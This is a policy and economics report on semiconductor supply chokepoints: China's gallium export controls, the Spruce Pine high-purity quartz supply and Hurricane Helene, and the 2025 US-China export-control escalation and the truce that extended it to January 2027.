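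The 2023 rule covered every destination equally, and officials approved most of the early applications, which also counts against treating it purely as punishment. In China Daily's *Export curbs imposed on gallium and germanium*, the Chinese semiconductor analyst Han Xiaomin said that the materials' military uses justified the controls and that the move might also be a countermeasure. Both explanations seem about right for 2023, because the licensing system had a plausible security purpose and China announced it at a moment when foreign governments would also take it as a warning.

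Announcement No. 46 is much harder to explain by security alone. The military clause already addressed any concern that gallium would end up in American weapons. The gallium clause extended the restrictions to civilian buyers, but only in the United States, the day after the US had tightened its chip controls. China later suspended only the gallium clause as part of a trade truce, which also suggests that security was not its only motive.

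China's 2023 controls had little visible success as a warning. The United States tightened its chip export rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, and the Netherlands extended its controls on chipmaking machines in September 2024. No public evidence shows that either country held back because of the threat to its gallium supply, though they might have gone further without it.

### What a full cut-off might cost

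The best-known estimate of the damage from a Chinese ban comes from the USGS report, which puts the loss to American GDP at $3.4 billion over a year. The estimate assumes that China stops all net exports of gallium and germanium to every country. Losing gallium alone would reduce GDP by $3.1 billion, and losing germanium alone would reduce it by $0.4 billion. The combined figure is slightly below their sum because the two shortages would hit some of the same industries.

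The calculation for gallium starts with the 169 tonnes that the world outside China used in 2022, of which 159 came from China. After a ban, the rest of the world would still have the 10 tonnes it already produced. The model adds 15 tonnes from stocks and 77.5 tonnes from idle plants, for a total of 102.5 tonnes, or 39.5 percent less than before. To find the price, it uses an estimate that buyers cut their consumption by about 5 percent when the price rises by 10 percent. This gives a price increase of

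(1 − 0.395)^(−1/0.53) ≈ 2.6 times.

The model then reduces America's supply by the same 39.5 percent and calculates the effects using a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another. It assigns all gallium use to semiconductor manufacturing and assumes that 7 percent of that industry's output depends on the metal. It then searches for the smallest change in production that keeps gallium use within the available supply. Finally, it subtracts the higher cost of gallium from chipmakers' profits.

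Semiconductor manufacturing bears 46.5 percent of the loss from a gallium ban. For both metals together, its share is about 40 percent, according to Metal Tech News (2024). The rest is spread across many industries that buy chips, including makers of circuit boards, vehicle electronics and computers. The shortage of gallium causes 94 percent of the loss and its higher price only 6 percent, because the metal costs so little.

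Because the gallium market is so opaque, the report also gives a low and a high case.

| | Low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese net exports lost (tonnes) | 96 | 159 | 214 |
| Stocks outside China (tonnes) | 24 | 15 | 3 |
| Idle capacity available (tonnes) | 114 | 77.5 | 41 |
| Fall in supply outside China | 33 percent | 39.5 percent | 76 percent |
| Price multiplied by | 2.1 | 2.6 | 14.8 |
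| Loss of US GDP | $1.7 billion | $3.1 billion | $8.2 billion |

Even the high case is far below an earlier estimate of $602 billion. That figure, which Funaiole and colleagues cite from a 2022 analysis by USGS experts, is the cost to the United States of losing 30 percent of the gallium supply. The 2024 report criticises the agency's older method for assuming that all of an industry's products need the metal. Under that assumption, a gallium shortage would hold back every kind of chip, when only about 7 percent of the industry's output uses gallium. The newer estimate is far more believable, though the 7 percent is a rough figure from conflicting market reports.

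The assumption about idle plants looks optimistic. Almost half of the 77.5 tonnes would come from Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, where production ended between 2013 and 2016, and the model assumes these plants could restart within six months. Even the high case appears to include Ukraine's 15 tonnes, because spare capacity in Japan, Russia and South Korea accounts for only 26 of the 41 tonnes. Output since 2023 provides a partial test. For a price increase of about 75 percent, the model predicts roughly 50 tonnes a year from outside China, but Dair estimates that actual output was 12 tonnes in both 2023 and 2024. Owners may have doubted that high prices would last, and a complete ban would give them a stronger reason to reopen. But if no idle plant restarted within the year, supply outside China would fall by 85 percent instead of 39.5 percent.

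The model also leaves out finished goods. If a gallium shortage stopped a factory in Taiwan from making phone components, the estimate would not include the losses of American companies that import those components. The model treats customers for gallium chips as similar to customers for chips in general, which probably explains why toy makers appear among the industries with the largest proportional losses.

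Announcement No. 46 restricted sales to the United States but left other countries free to apply for licences, so the $3.4 billion is not a forecast of its effect. American companies could still buy recycled gallium, or wafers made in Japan and Germany. The loss from this measure alone should therefore be smaller, as long as those two countries keep receiving Chinese gallium.

GDP is also a poor measure of military harm. At the Chinese price of October 2024, the 77 kilograms of gallium that a THAAD missile defence battery reportedly needs would cost about $32,000. If the metal never arrived, the model's estimate would include the lost production but not the consequences of having one battery fewer in a war.

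## High-purity quartz: the shortage of 2022 and 2023 and the hurricane of 2024

China supplies gallium that the United States depends on, but it relies on the United States for much of its high-purity quartz. In 2022 and 2023 the solar industry, which grows silicon in the same kind of crucible as the chip industry, wanted more quartz than the mines at Spruce Pine could supply, and the average price of the quartz more than doubled. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene stopped all production there. Chipmakers had enough stock to carry on, and one of the two mining companies resumed production after two weeks.

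### Why crucibles need pure quartz and wear out

Pulling a large silicon crystal can take days, and the molten silicon dissolves the crucible's inner wall the whole time. Quartz is silicon dioxide, which reacts with the silicon to form silicon monoxide:

SiO₂ + Si → 2 SiO.

Most of the silicon monoxide evaporates, but many of the quartz's impurities stay in the melt. Dissolving 1 kilogram of quartz with 10 parts per million of impurities into 100 kilograms of silicon adds 0.1 parts per million, while quartz with 50 parts per million would add 0.5. The growing crystal excludes most metals but readily takes up boron. Wafer makers often add only a few tens of boron atoms per billion silicon atoms, so even a little extra from the crucible matters.

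Impurities also shorten the crucible's life. Its wall is quartz glass, which softens in the heat and gradually crystallizes into cristobalite. Impurities such as sodium and potassium speed up this change. Flakes of cristobalite can break off, drift to the ingot and spoil its single-crystal structure. When the furnace cools, the leftover silicon expands as it freezes, and the crucible usually cracks.

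Manufacturers can often use a crucible only once, according to Ed Conway, who wrote about Spruce Pine in his 2023 book *Material World* and spoke to Brumfiel, Neuman and Domonoske (2024) for *A tiny town just got slammed by Helene*. Solar manufacturers extend a crucible's life by adding more silicon and pulling several ingots before they let the furnace cool. Either way, a wafer maker needs a steady supply of new crucibles, whereas a chipmaker that already owns an EUV machine can keep printing with it for some time after exports stop.

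Crucible makers can save the best quartz for the inner layer, which touches the silicon, and use cheaper quartz for the outside.

### What Spruce Pine provides

The American Ceramic Society's account of the deposit, *Strategic silica sourcing*, traces the quartz's purity to the molten rock it came from. That rock formed deep underground with almost no water, so it contained few of the impurities that water brings, and it cooled over about 100 million years. The quartz is 99.999 percent silica, the purest natural quartz known. It still needs extensive processing, and The Quartz Corp's *High purity quartz* describes how the company crushes the ore, separates the quartz from other minerals and purifies it in several stages.

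Both operators are foreign-owned. Sibelco, a Belgian company, mines two orebodies that it expects could last more than 100 years, and runs two mineral-processing and two chemical-processing plants. The Quartz Corp, a joint venture half owned by the French minerals group Imerys, refines quartz at Drag in northern Norway.

Both companies guard their methods closely. According to Conway's book, as reported in Axios' *Helene took out an N.C. town the entire tech world relies on*, Sibelco has led outside contractors blindfolded to the machine they had come to repair. Neither company publishes its output in tonnes, so estimates of Spruce Pine's market share vary, and they also count different things.

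| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Less than 85 percent | All high-purity quartz shipped in 2023 |
| 70 to 90 percent | High-purity quartz used in electronics |
| About 95 percent | Ultra-high-purity quartz |
| Nearly all | Premium grades that a producer can make economically at scale |

The first and last estimates come from the consultancy CRU. Chen, Thomas and Johnson report in *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* that Sibelco, The Quartz Corp and the Chinese company Pacific Quartz together shipped about 85 percent of the 2023 total, so the two American operations must have shipped less. They also write that only the two American operations can make the advanced grades at scale. The electronics range comes from Hunterbrook Media. The 95 percent figure comes from the market researcher TECHCET, and Semiconductor Digest published it.

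Some sources also give a figure of 99 percent, which is plausible only for the narrowest category, such as quartz for the inner layer of crucibles used for chips. Given Pacific Quartz's sales, it cannot be right for high-purity quartz as a whole.

The estimate of leverage depends on which figure is used. Under the cost formula with an elasticity of 5, losing 70 percent of supply would raise a buyer's costs by about a third, and losing 95 percent would more than double them.

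### The solar boom and the price of quartz

Until 2021 the high-purity quartz market was small and stable. The solar industry's demand then rose from 28,000 tonnes in 2021 to 65,000 in 2023, mostly because of growth in China, and the average price went from under $10 a kilogram to over $20, according to Chen and colleagues. Supply grew too, but not fast enough. Sibelco (2023) expected its output that year to be over 70 percent higher than in 2019.

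High-purity quartz was rationed largely by price. Chen and colleagues attribute the price rise partly to a thin spot market, where buyers without long-term contracts compete for what is left. Meanwhile, Sibelco was signing long-term agreements under which solar companies paid part of the cost in advance, so large manufacturers with spare cash were probably better protected than small ones.

The evidence on how the chip industry's quartz buyers fared is indirect. Chen and colleagues describe record prices but mention no wafer maker that stopped work for lack of quartz. The chip industry uses less quartz than the solar industry, and the crucible is a small part of the cost of a wafer, so its buyers could outbid solar companies for the best grades. Solar manufacturers could more easily accept poorer quartz and replace their crucibles sooner.

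Even solar companies could afford the extra cost. Paying $10 more per kilogram for 65 million kilograms a year comes to $650 million, in an industry with annual sales of tens of billions of dollars. The shortage made quartz expensive and probably slowed some manufacturers, but the industry kept growing.

The boom ended in 2024, when the price of quartz collapsed because Chinese solar companies had built too many factories. Prices for the best grades held up. The Quartz Corp's accounts show that its fortunes changed sharply.

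| First half of | Revenue | Profit before interest, tax and depreciation | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €264 million | €199 million | €156 million |
| 2025 | €82 million | €24 million | €12 million |
| 2026 | €86 million | €44 million | €29 million |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Imerys (2025), and those for 2026 from Imerys' *2026 Half-Year Financial Report* (2026). Early in 2024, the company's profit before interest, tax and depreciation was three-quarters of its revenue, which shows how much customers would pay when they had few other suppliers. A year later, customers were using up their stocks and hardly needed to buy. Part of the recovery in profits in 2026 came from one-off sales.

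In Imerys' *Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the finance chief reports that The Quartz Corp's sales for semiconductors and optical fibre held up well in 2024. Imerys' chief executive, Alessandro Dazza, calls this smaller part of the business much steadier than solar.

### Two weeks without Spruce Pine

Sibelco and The Quartz Corp stopped work on 26 September 2024, as Helene approached. Spruce Pine received more than 24 inches of rain. The North Toe River flooded the lower part of the town with about 10 feet of water, and residents lost power, water and telephone service. The flood also wrecked the railway that carried the quartz out. TECHCET's sources estimated that 40 miles of track were damaged and thought repairs might take months.

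Neither quarry was producing when the reporter Horwitz visited on 2 October. *We've got a lot of people killed here* describes Quartz Corp workers clearing roads for their neighbours and a plant manager who could not give a reopening date. Sibelco's director of operations told Horwitz that the mine's condition was "not as dire as you might read online", though other employees still did not know how badly the flood had damaged the refineries. On 4 October Sibelco reported only minor damage.

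Sibelco announced on 10 October that production and shipments had restarted, according to *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024) by Project Blue, a minerals consultancy. That was 14 days after it closed. The more familiar figure of about ten days, found in accounts such as Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens ten days after Hurricane Helene's devastation*, is counted loosely from the storm. On 11 October, Project Blue did not yet know when The Quartz Corp would resume. Chen and colleagues report that both companies resumed sooner than people had feared.

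The chipmakers TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Infineon expected no significant disruption because they had enough stock. Nobody published the size of these stocks, though TECHCET thought they might last a few months. Buyers could draw on stocks of quartz, finished crucibles, ingots and wafers along the supply chain. Two weeks of lost production is about 4 percent of a year's output. If the industry had three months' supply, the closure would have used up roughly 15 percent of it.

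Chen and colleagues found no acute effect on the quartz market, which makes any large loss of wafer output very unlikely. But Sibelco's own recovery was slow. The company restarted in October 2024 and expected to return to full capacity gradually, and Sibelco (2026) describes the quartz business as still recovering from the hurricane during 2025.

### The forecasts and what happened

Some forecasts that week were alarming. Yinan Wang, a geologist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wrote that "all semiconductor production may grind to a halt in six months". Hunterbrook Media quoted him alongside an unnamed expert from Conway's book, who had claimed that a crop duster loaded with the right powder could have the same effect. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund owned shares in Ferroglobe and Nordic Mining, two companies that stood to gain from a quartz shortage.

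Most of the forecasts were conditional. Wang's applied only if the flood had severely damaged the plants. Conway told Axios that the industry could manage a few weeks' closure but that a longer one might cause "another crisis". The solar analyst Johannes Bernreuter also saw a danger to solar ingots only if the closure lasted more than a few weeks. Vikram Sekar, an engineer at the chip company Qualcomm, expected a quick recovery if only transport was affected. The closure was too short to disprove any of these forecasts.

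TECHCET predicted more firmly that higher costs would pass through the supply chain and might raise the price of electronics. There is little sign of this in the quartz market. The consultancy TechInsights noted in *The Chip Insider* that even the worst earlier supply shocks had not materially affected the chip industry's annual sales growth. That record is reassuring, but none of those shocks involved the long-term loss of Spruce Pine.

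The hurricane also struck at a fortunate time. Solar had been in a downturn since mid-2024, according to Sibelco's annual results (2025), so the largest group of customers already had more quartz than it needed. On the Imerys call, an analyst suggested that Chinese buyers might have a year and a half of stock, but Dazza said he had no idea. The same two-week stoppage could have been much more disruptive a year earlier, when prices were at their peak and little quartz was for sale.

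Weak demand can make stocks last much longer during a supply disruption. Suppose buyers hold three months' worth of normal consumption. If all production stops, the stock lasts three months. If production recovers to half its usual level, the stock covers the other half of consumption for six months. If demand has meanwhile fallen to 70 percent of normal, the stock needs to cover only 20 percent of normal consumption and lasts 15 months.

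Once stocks ran out, the effect on the chip industry would depend on whether Spruce Pine was still producing some quartz. Solar companies normally take most of the quartz, so even a badly reduced output might meet chipmakers' needs if it went to them first. If Spruce Pine produced nothing for a year, chipmakers would have to find another source of the best grades. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by TechSpot, expected a long loss to cause a few years of major disruption while producers scaled up alternatives, and Helene provides no evidence against that view.

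Having two operators gives limited protection. They work on the same deposit and depend on the same roads, railway and power network, so one storm stopped both.

### Quartz as a possible lever

Since 2024, the companies have described a tariff dispute rather than an embargo. Sibelco (2025) blamed part of its weak first half on a disruption in quartz exports from the United States to China during tariff negotiations, but did not attribute the disruption to an export ban by either government. A more likely explanation is that high Chinese tariffs on American goods in the spring of 2025 made the quartz more expensive for Chinese buyers.

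Sibelco (2026) describes the solar quartz market as strong in the first quarter of 2025, which suggests that much of the damage came in the second quarter, after the tariffs rose. But The Quartz Corp's business improved in the second quarter. It may have avoided some of the tariffs by shipping from Norway, or the two companies' customers may have worked through their stocks at different speeds.

In 2023 and 2024, North Carolina legislators discussed House Bill 385, which could have banned Chinese ownership of the mines, along with ownership from other countries that the United States treats as adversaries. An owner from a friendly country could still have sold quartz to Chinese customers. China designated high-purity quartz a critical mineral in 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could lead to Chinese export controls, but China is a large importer, so the designation looks more like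 a push for domestic supply.

If the United States banned quartz sales to China, the solar industry would face the largest shortage in tonnes because it uses the most quartz. China makes nearly all the world's solar wafers. Manufacturers there would first use their stocks, then put more Chinese quartz into the inner layers of their crucibles. They would probably have to replace crucibles more often and scrap more silicon, which would raise costs but not necessarily stop production.

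Chinese companies that grow silicon for chips would have more trouble, because they need purer material. But they also need much less of it, and could outbid solar companies for the best of the domestic supply. China could also import finished wafers, unless the United States persuaded Japan, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea to stop selling them. AI chips would be especially hard to target this way. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams and has room for roughly 60 of the largest processors, so a stock of 100,000 wafers would weigh only 13 tonnes and could yield up to six million processors, before allowing for defects.

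A ban on quartz sales to China alone would spare America's allies a direct loss, but it would raise the price of solar panels in Europe, which buys most of them from China. Allied governments would also have to stop their own companies from reselling quartz or crucibles. China could retaliate by withholding gallium. A wider ban would be self-defeating, because Japanese, German, Taiwanese and South Korean companies grow most of the silicon for the world's advanced chips, including those that American AI companies buy.

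A ban would also hurt Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, the two mining companies, because they could not easily replace Chinese solar manufacturers, who dominate their largest market. ASML was less exposed, since it could sell an EUV machine to another customer when the Netherlands kept it from China. Sibelco has also taken advance payments from solar customers, so a ban could leave it with contracts it could not fulfil.

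### Alternatives to Spruce Pine

The largest planned increase in supply was at Spruce Pine. In April 2023 Sibelco announced a $200 million expansion to double its capacity there by 2025. Later that year it began planning a second expansion, costing about $500 million between 2024 and 2027, because solar companies had agreed to buy even more quartz. In October 2024 Project Blue reported that the first expansion was on schedule. The case for the second has since weakened along with the solar market.

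Further investment may follow. At a rally in North Carolina on 20 October 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that Sibelco would build a quartz plant worth "hundreds of millions of dollars", but gave no details (Collins, 2026, *Lutnick announces investment to boost semiconductor production in North Carolina*). Sibelco did not confirm the project and told a local newspaper that it was waiting for official word from the government (Lynch, *Trump's latest NC factory announcement completely backfires*). More capacity at Spruce Pine would help meet demand in another solar boom, but it would do little to protect supply from another flood and would make the world more dependent on one place.

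China has the strongest reason to look for other sources. Pacific Quartz already produces on a large scale, though Chen and colleagues do not count it among the makers of premium grades. In April 2026 researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China and the China Geological Survey published a study of granites in Tibet. *Tibet quartz discovery boosts China's self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials* (Bela, 2026) reports their conclusion that the rock could yield quartz with more than 99.995 percent silica. Quartz at that threshold would contain up to 50 parts per million of impurities, five times as much as quartz of 99.999 percent. The study evaluates the rock's potential, which is a long way from a working mine.

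Existing sources in other countries produce lower-grade quartz than Spruce Pine, but in 2024 companies were exploring or developing deposits in Norway, Canada, Sri Lanka and Australia. Ferroglobe said it would begin producing high-purity quartz in South Carolina in the second half of that year, with a capacity of more than 300,000 tonnes a year. By the end of September it had not announced any production or sales. Its planned capacity was more than four times what the solar industry used in 2023, so much of the quartz was presumably for less demanding uses.

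A new mine also needs a refining plant, which Wang thought would take several months to build. That estimate seems optimistic. Crucible and wafer makers must then test the quartz over many production runs before they trust it with expensive silicon. Chen and colleagues therefore expect new producers to face a long wait. They also consider suitable rock scarcer than processing capacity.

More thorough refining improves ordinary quartz only to a point. Acid can remove specks of other minerals and dirt on the surface of the grains, but it cannot easily reach aluminium or titanium atoms that have replaced silicon inside the crystal, so the choice of rock still matters greatly. Refined lower-grade quartz is more useful for the outer layers of a crucible, which can save better material for the inside.

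Synthetic silica avoids the geological problem because manufacturers make it from purified chemicals. Its price matters much less for chips than for solar panels. If the inner layer of a crucible needs 10 kilograms of quartz and the crucible yields enough silicon for 1,000 wafers, switching would add $1,880 per crucible, or less than $2 per wafer, at Goodin's estimates of $200 a kilogram for synthetic crystal and $12 for natural quartz. A blank advanced wafer sells for around $100. But replacing all 65,000 tonnes of quartz that the solar industry used in 2023 would add about $12 billion a year. These sums are rough because the $200 estimate is for finished crystals, and crucible makers would use synthetic powder.

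For chips, the main obstacle to synthetic silica is production capacity rather than cost. Brumfiel and colleagues report that artificial substitutes cannot yet meet world demand. Dazza told investors in 2025 that there was "no substitution in sight" for The Quartz Corp's product, though he had an interest in saying so.

Helene drew attention to the risk, but the solar slump has made it harder to raise money for alternatives. In mid-2026, Sibelco still described the market for solar quartz as difficult. An investor in a new mine would have to compete with an established producer that has spare capacity and a century's worth of ore. Wafer makers can protect themselves against another long closure sooner by holding more quartz and finished crucibles.

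## Escalation in 2025 and a truce extended to January 2027

Within eleven days in the autumn of 2025, the United States widened its blacklist of foreign companies, the Dutch government took powers over a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China claimed control over foreign products that contain its rare earths. On 30 October Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to suspend most of the new American and Chinese rules, along with China's policy of refusing gallium sales to the United States by default. The two governments have since extended the truce to January 2027. But in the spring of 2026 very little raw gallium was leaving China, and its price abroad had tripled in just over a year.

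The dispute had been growing since April 2025. After Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in products such as strong magnets, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell so sharply that several car production lines in the United States and Europe shut down, according to S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026). Exports recovered in June and July, but both sides had seen how quickly China's licensing rules could hurt foreign factories.

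### The Affiliates Rule and Nexperia

The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them goods covered by American export law needs a licence, and officials generally presume that applications should be denied (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Before the bureau's 2025 rule, the restrictions did not apply to a listed company's subsidiary if it was a separate legal entity. A listed company could therefore create a new firm and buy through it, so officials had to keep adding names to the list.

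The Affiliates Rule closed this gap on 29 September 2025. The rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), automatically restricts any company in which one or more listed companies own a combined 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. Two listed owners with 25 percent each are therefore enough. Exporters have to find out who owns their customers and are liable even for an honest mistake.

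Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, was one of the companies affected. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since 2 December 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025). On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

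The Dutch government said it acted because of the chief executive's conduct, alleging improper transfers of money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. But its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) also mentions efforts to win Nexperia an exemption from the Affiliates Rule, so the American rule was at least part of the problem the government was trying to solve.

From 4 October, China barred Nexperia from exporting certain parts made at its Chinese sites, according to TrendForce's *Dutch Government Seizes Control of Chinese-Owned Nexperia Over Alleged Technology Leak Risks* (2025). The Dutch made their own order public eight days later. The Netherlands had legal authority over Nexperia's headquarters, but about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that packages and tests the chips. Nexperia's European factories could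 keep making wafers, but the company could not quickly replace the Dongguan plant, which turned most of them into finished chips. Several European carmakers soon ran short of chips.

Many factories could package simple chips, so Dongguan was a chokepoint only for as long as it would take to move the work elsewhere, but that was long enough to matter. China had already begun to ease its block when Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, describing China's steps to restore the supply as "a show of goodwill". The Dutch retreat was partial, because the court case continued.

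The two halves of the company have since become more separate. Nexperia's Chinese unit started looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025 and has gradually rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants over what it calls a competing supply chain. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). If both halves find new partners, neither government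 will be able to repeat its 2025 actions with the same effect.

### How China's October rules could have reached ASML

On 9 October 2025 China issued six notices covering more rare earths, the equipment and technology for processing them, battery materials and synthetic diamond. The most ambitious was Announcement No. 61, which applied to certain products made outside China. The American law firm Pillsbury describes it as China's first attempt to apply its export control law beyond its borders in this way, and compares it to the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to send a covered product to another country in any of three cases:

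- the product was itself a controlled rare-earth item from China;
- controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value;
- its maker had used Chinese technology for producing or recycling rare earths or magnets.

ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets, so the second test could have affected the company, depending largely on what counted as the product. A standard EUV machine sells for roughly €235 million, so a complete machine might well have fallen below the threshold, which it would have reached only if its rare earths were worth €235,000. But a motor costing €10,000 would have needed a licence if it contained €10 worth of rare earths. A supplier in Japan that built Chinese magnets into such a motor might have needed China's permission to send it to ASML. ASML might then have needed permission to send the same motor to a chipmaker in Taiwan as a spare part.

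This is an inference from the wording of the rule, which covered only certain products and which China suspended before officials had a record of applying it. Still, the rule could have reached very far, because its threshold was 250 times lower than the American threshold of 25 percent, which the EUV machine fell below in 2019.

China had in effect copied the American rules it objected to. Announcement No. 61 extended restrictions to the affiliates of designated companies, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*. Pillsbury suggests that the notices may have been a response to the Affiliates Rule. The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (2025), reads them as both a reply to recent American restrictions and a further step in building China's own control system. China's existing work on that system helps explain how it could publish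 six detailed notices only ten days after the American rule.

ASML's suppliers may still face delays during the truce. China suspended the October notices but kept its April 2025 licence requirement for exports of seven rare earths and their magnets. A European motor maker may therefore still have to wait for magnets from China, though it no longer needs China's permission to sell the motor.

### The bargain in Busan

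Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, after the United States threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to suspend the October rules worldwide, allow exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and buy more American soybeans. The United States agreed to lower its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year.

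China therefore obtained the suspension of an American export control, which its gallium restrictions had not visibly achieved in 2023 or 2024. But the suspended rule was only a month old, and the published American concessions include nothing on AI chips or lithography machines. The threat to rare-earth supplies probably mattered more than gallium, since shortages had already stopped car production lines and the October rules would have affected many more industries.

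The two governments described the gallium part of the deal differently. The White House announced that China would issue "general licenses" for gallium and several other minerals, to benefit American users and their suppliers around the world. A general licence normally covers many shipments, so the exporter doesn't have to apply for each one. The White House said this meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023".

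The one-sentence Chinese notice, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025), suspends the second clause of Announcement No. 46, the presumption of denial, until 27 November 2026. It does not mention general licences. Exporters still needed a licence for gallium, and the ban on sales to American military users continued, as CISTEC pointed out the next day. The White House had described a return to the rules of early 2023, but the notice restored those of late 2024, except that the military ban remained.

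Pillsbury found no mention of general licences in the other Chinese announcements after the summit either. China was reportedly considering a "validated end-user" system that would make exports easier for American companies that do not supply the military. Such a system would be of little use to a company that makes gallium nitride chips for both radar and data centres.

The difference in wording would not have mattered if Chinese officials had approved the applications, but American officials were still complaining of mineral shortages when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House said afterwards that China would address concerns over "yttrium, scandium, neodymium, and indium", among other minerals, but did not name gallium. China's summary of the summit did not mention rare earths. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told S&P Global that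 the American wording suggested China would keep its licensing system.

### What happened to gallium after the truce

The best public test of the truce is a May 2026 CSIS analysis by Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole, which compared trade records, prices and company reports. China's exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal not yet made into wafers, fell by 94 percent in 2025 and had not recovered in 2026. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

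The gap between the Chinese and foreign prices is better evidence of a restriction than the rise in the foreign price. If only demand had risen, traders could have bought gallium in China and sold it abroad until the prices moved closer together, so a large gap can last only if something stops that trade.

The price also allows a rough estimate of the shortage. With the response to price assumed in the USGS model, a rise from about $600 to $1,850, or 3.1 times as much, would cut consumption to

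3.1^(−0.53) ≈ 0.55

of its earlier level, a drop of 45 percent. The actual drop was probably smaller, because some of the demand came from companies building up stocks rather than using the metal.

American buyers found other sources. US imports of raw gallium increased in 2025, and their value rose from about $4 million to about $15 million, partly because of the higher price. China's share was below 5 percent, down from roughly 38 percent in 2022. Most of the metal came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which have plants that recycle gallium from chipmaking scrap, so Powers-Riggs and colleagues think much of it was originally Chinese.

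Recycling can supplement the supply of new gallium but not replace it. Suppose a wafer maker can recover 60 percent of the gallium it uses. From 100 kilograms of new metal it gets 60 kilograms to use again, then 36, then about 22, and so on, for a total of about 250 kilograms including the first use. If no new metal arrives, each round is 40 percent smaller than the last. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, reported that a shortage of scrap was limiting its growth despite strong demand.

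Customs data can mislead in a market this small. Chinese records show almost no gallium going to the United States since 2023, while American records show imports from China until March 2025. Both could be correct if the Chinese exporter named a third country as the destination and the American importer named China as the origin. Countries also classify gallium differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Companies move metal between their own plants, as Neo probably does between Canada and the United States, so the same kilogram can count as an import more than once, and some of the rise in American imports may not be extra gallium.

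The 94 percent figure also excludes gallium exported in wafers. AXT still had no permits to send its wafers to the United States, where its customers count as "dual use", but it had generally received them for Asia and Europe. Total gallium exports must therefore have fallen by less than exports of raw metal. Some gallium is also smuggled out, which the price gap encourages, but not enough has reached the market to end the shortage.

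These gaps in the data make the American import figures uncertain. They are much less likely to account for the collapse in Chinese exports, because the price gap and the reports from AXT and Neo are also evidence of it. The harm to American industry is less clear. Powers-Riggs and colleagues document high prices and suppliers short of metal, but do not identify any factory that had to stop work.

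### Why the exports did not resume

Powers-Riggs and colleagues offer four possible explanations and do not choose between them. The simplest is a backlog at the Commerce Ministry, which has to verify detailed information about each buyer. This was plausible in the first weeks after Busan but became less so as the months passed. It also fits poorly with AXT's experience, since the ministry was approving wafers for Asia and Europe.

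Chinese officials may instead worry that the gallium would end up in American weapons. That would explain why they singled out AXT's American customers, many of which may sell to both military and civilian buyers. It could also explain part of the fall in exports to other countries, if officials feared that buyers there would pass the metal on. But if security were their only concern, they should have approved exports to some clearly civilian American customers.

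China may also want to help its own manufacturers of gallium nitride and gallium oxide chips. Restricting raw metal while exporting wafers would keep more of the valuable work in China, and this is roughly how China treats buyers outside the United States. A reliable supply of gallium would help these manufacturers a good deal if foreign competitors couldn't get one, although a lower price would hardly matter. This does not explain China's refusal to let AXT sell wafers to American customers.

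The remaining possibility is that China is keeping gallium scarce as leverage in talks with the Trump administration. This explanation fits the refusals to American customers, and China would lose little export revenue by restricting supply. However, leverage works best when the other side knows what it must do to restore the supply, and China has made no public demand tied to gallium permits.

A mixture of motives seems most likely. Security and bargaining together explain the treatment of American buyers, and industrial policy may explain why so little raw metal goes anywhere else. If American customers quickly received permits after a wider trade deal, bargaining was probably the main reason. If only the civilian companies among them did, security would look more important.

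### Two more months

The truce was due to end in November 2026. On 23 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension to 10 January 2027 after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and said they had discussed whether they could reach "a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Both governments then renewed their suspensions.

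| Suspended measure | First suspension ended | Renewed until |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's six notices of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's presumption of denial for gallium | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

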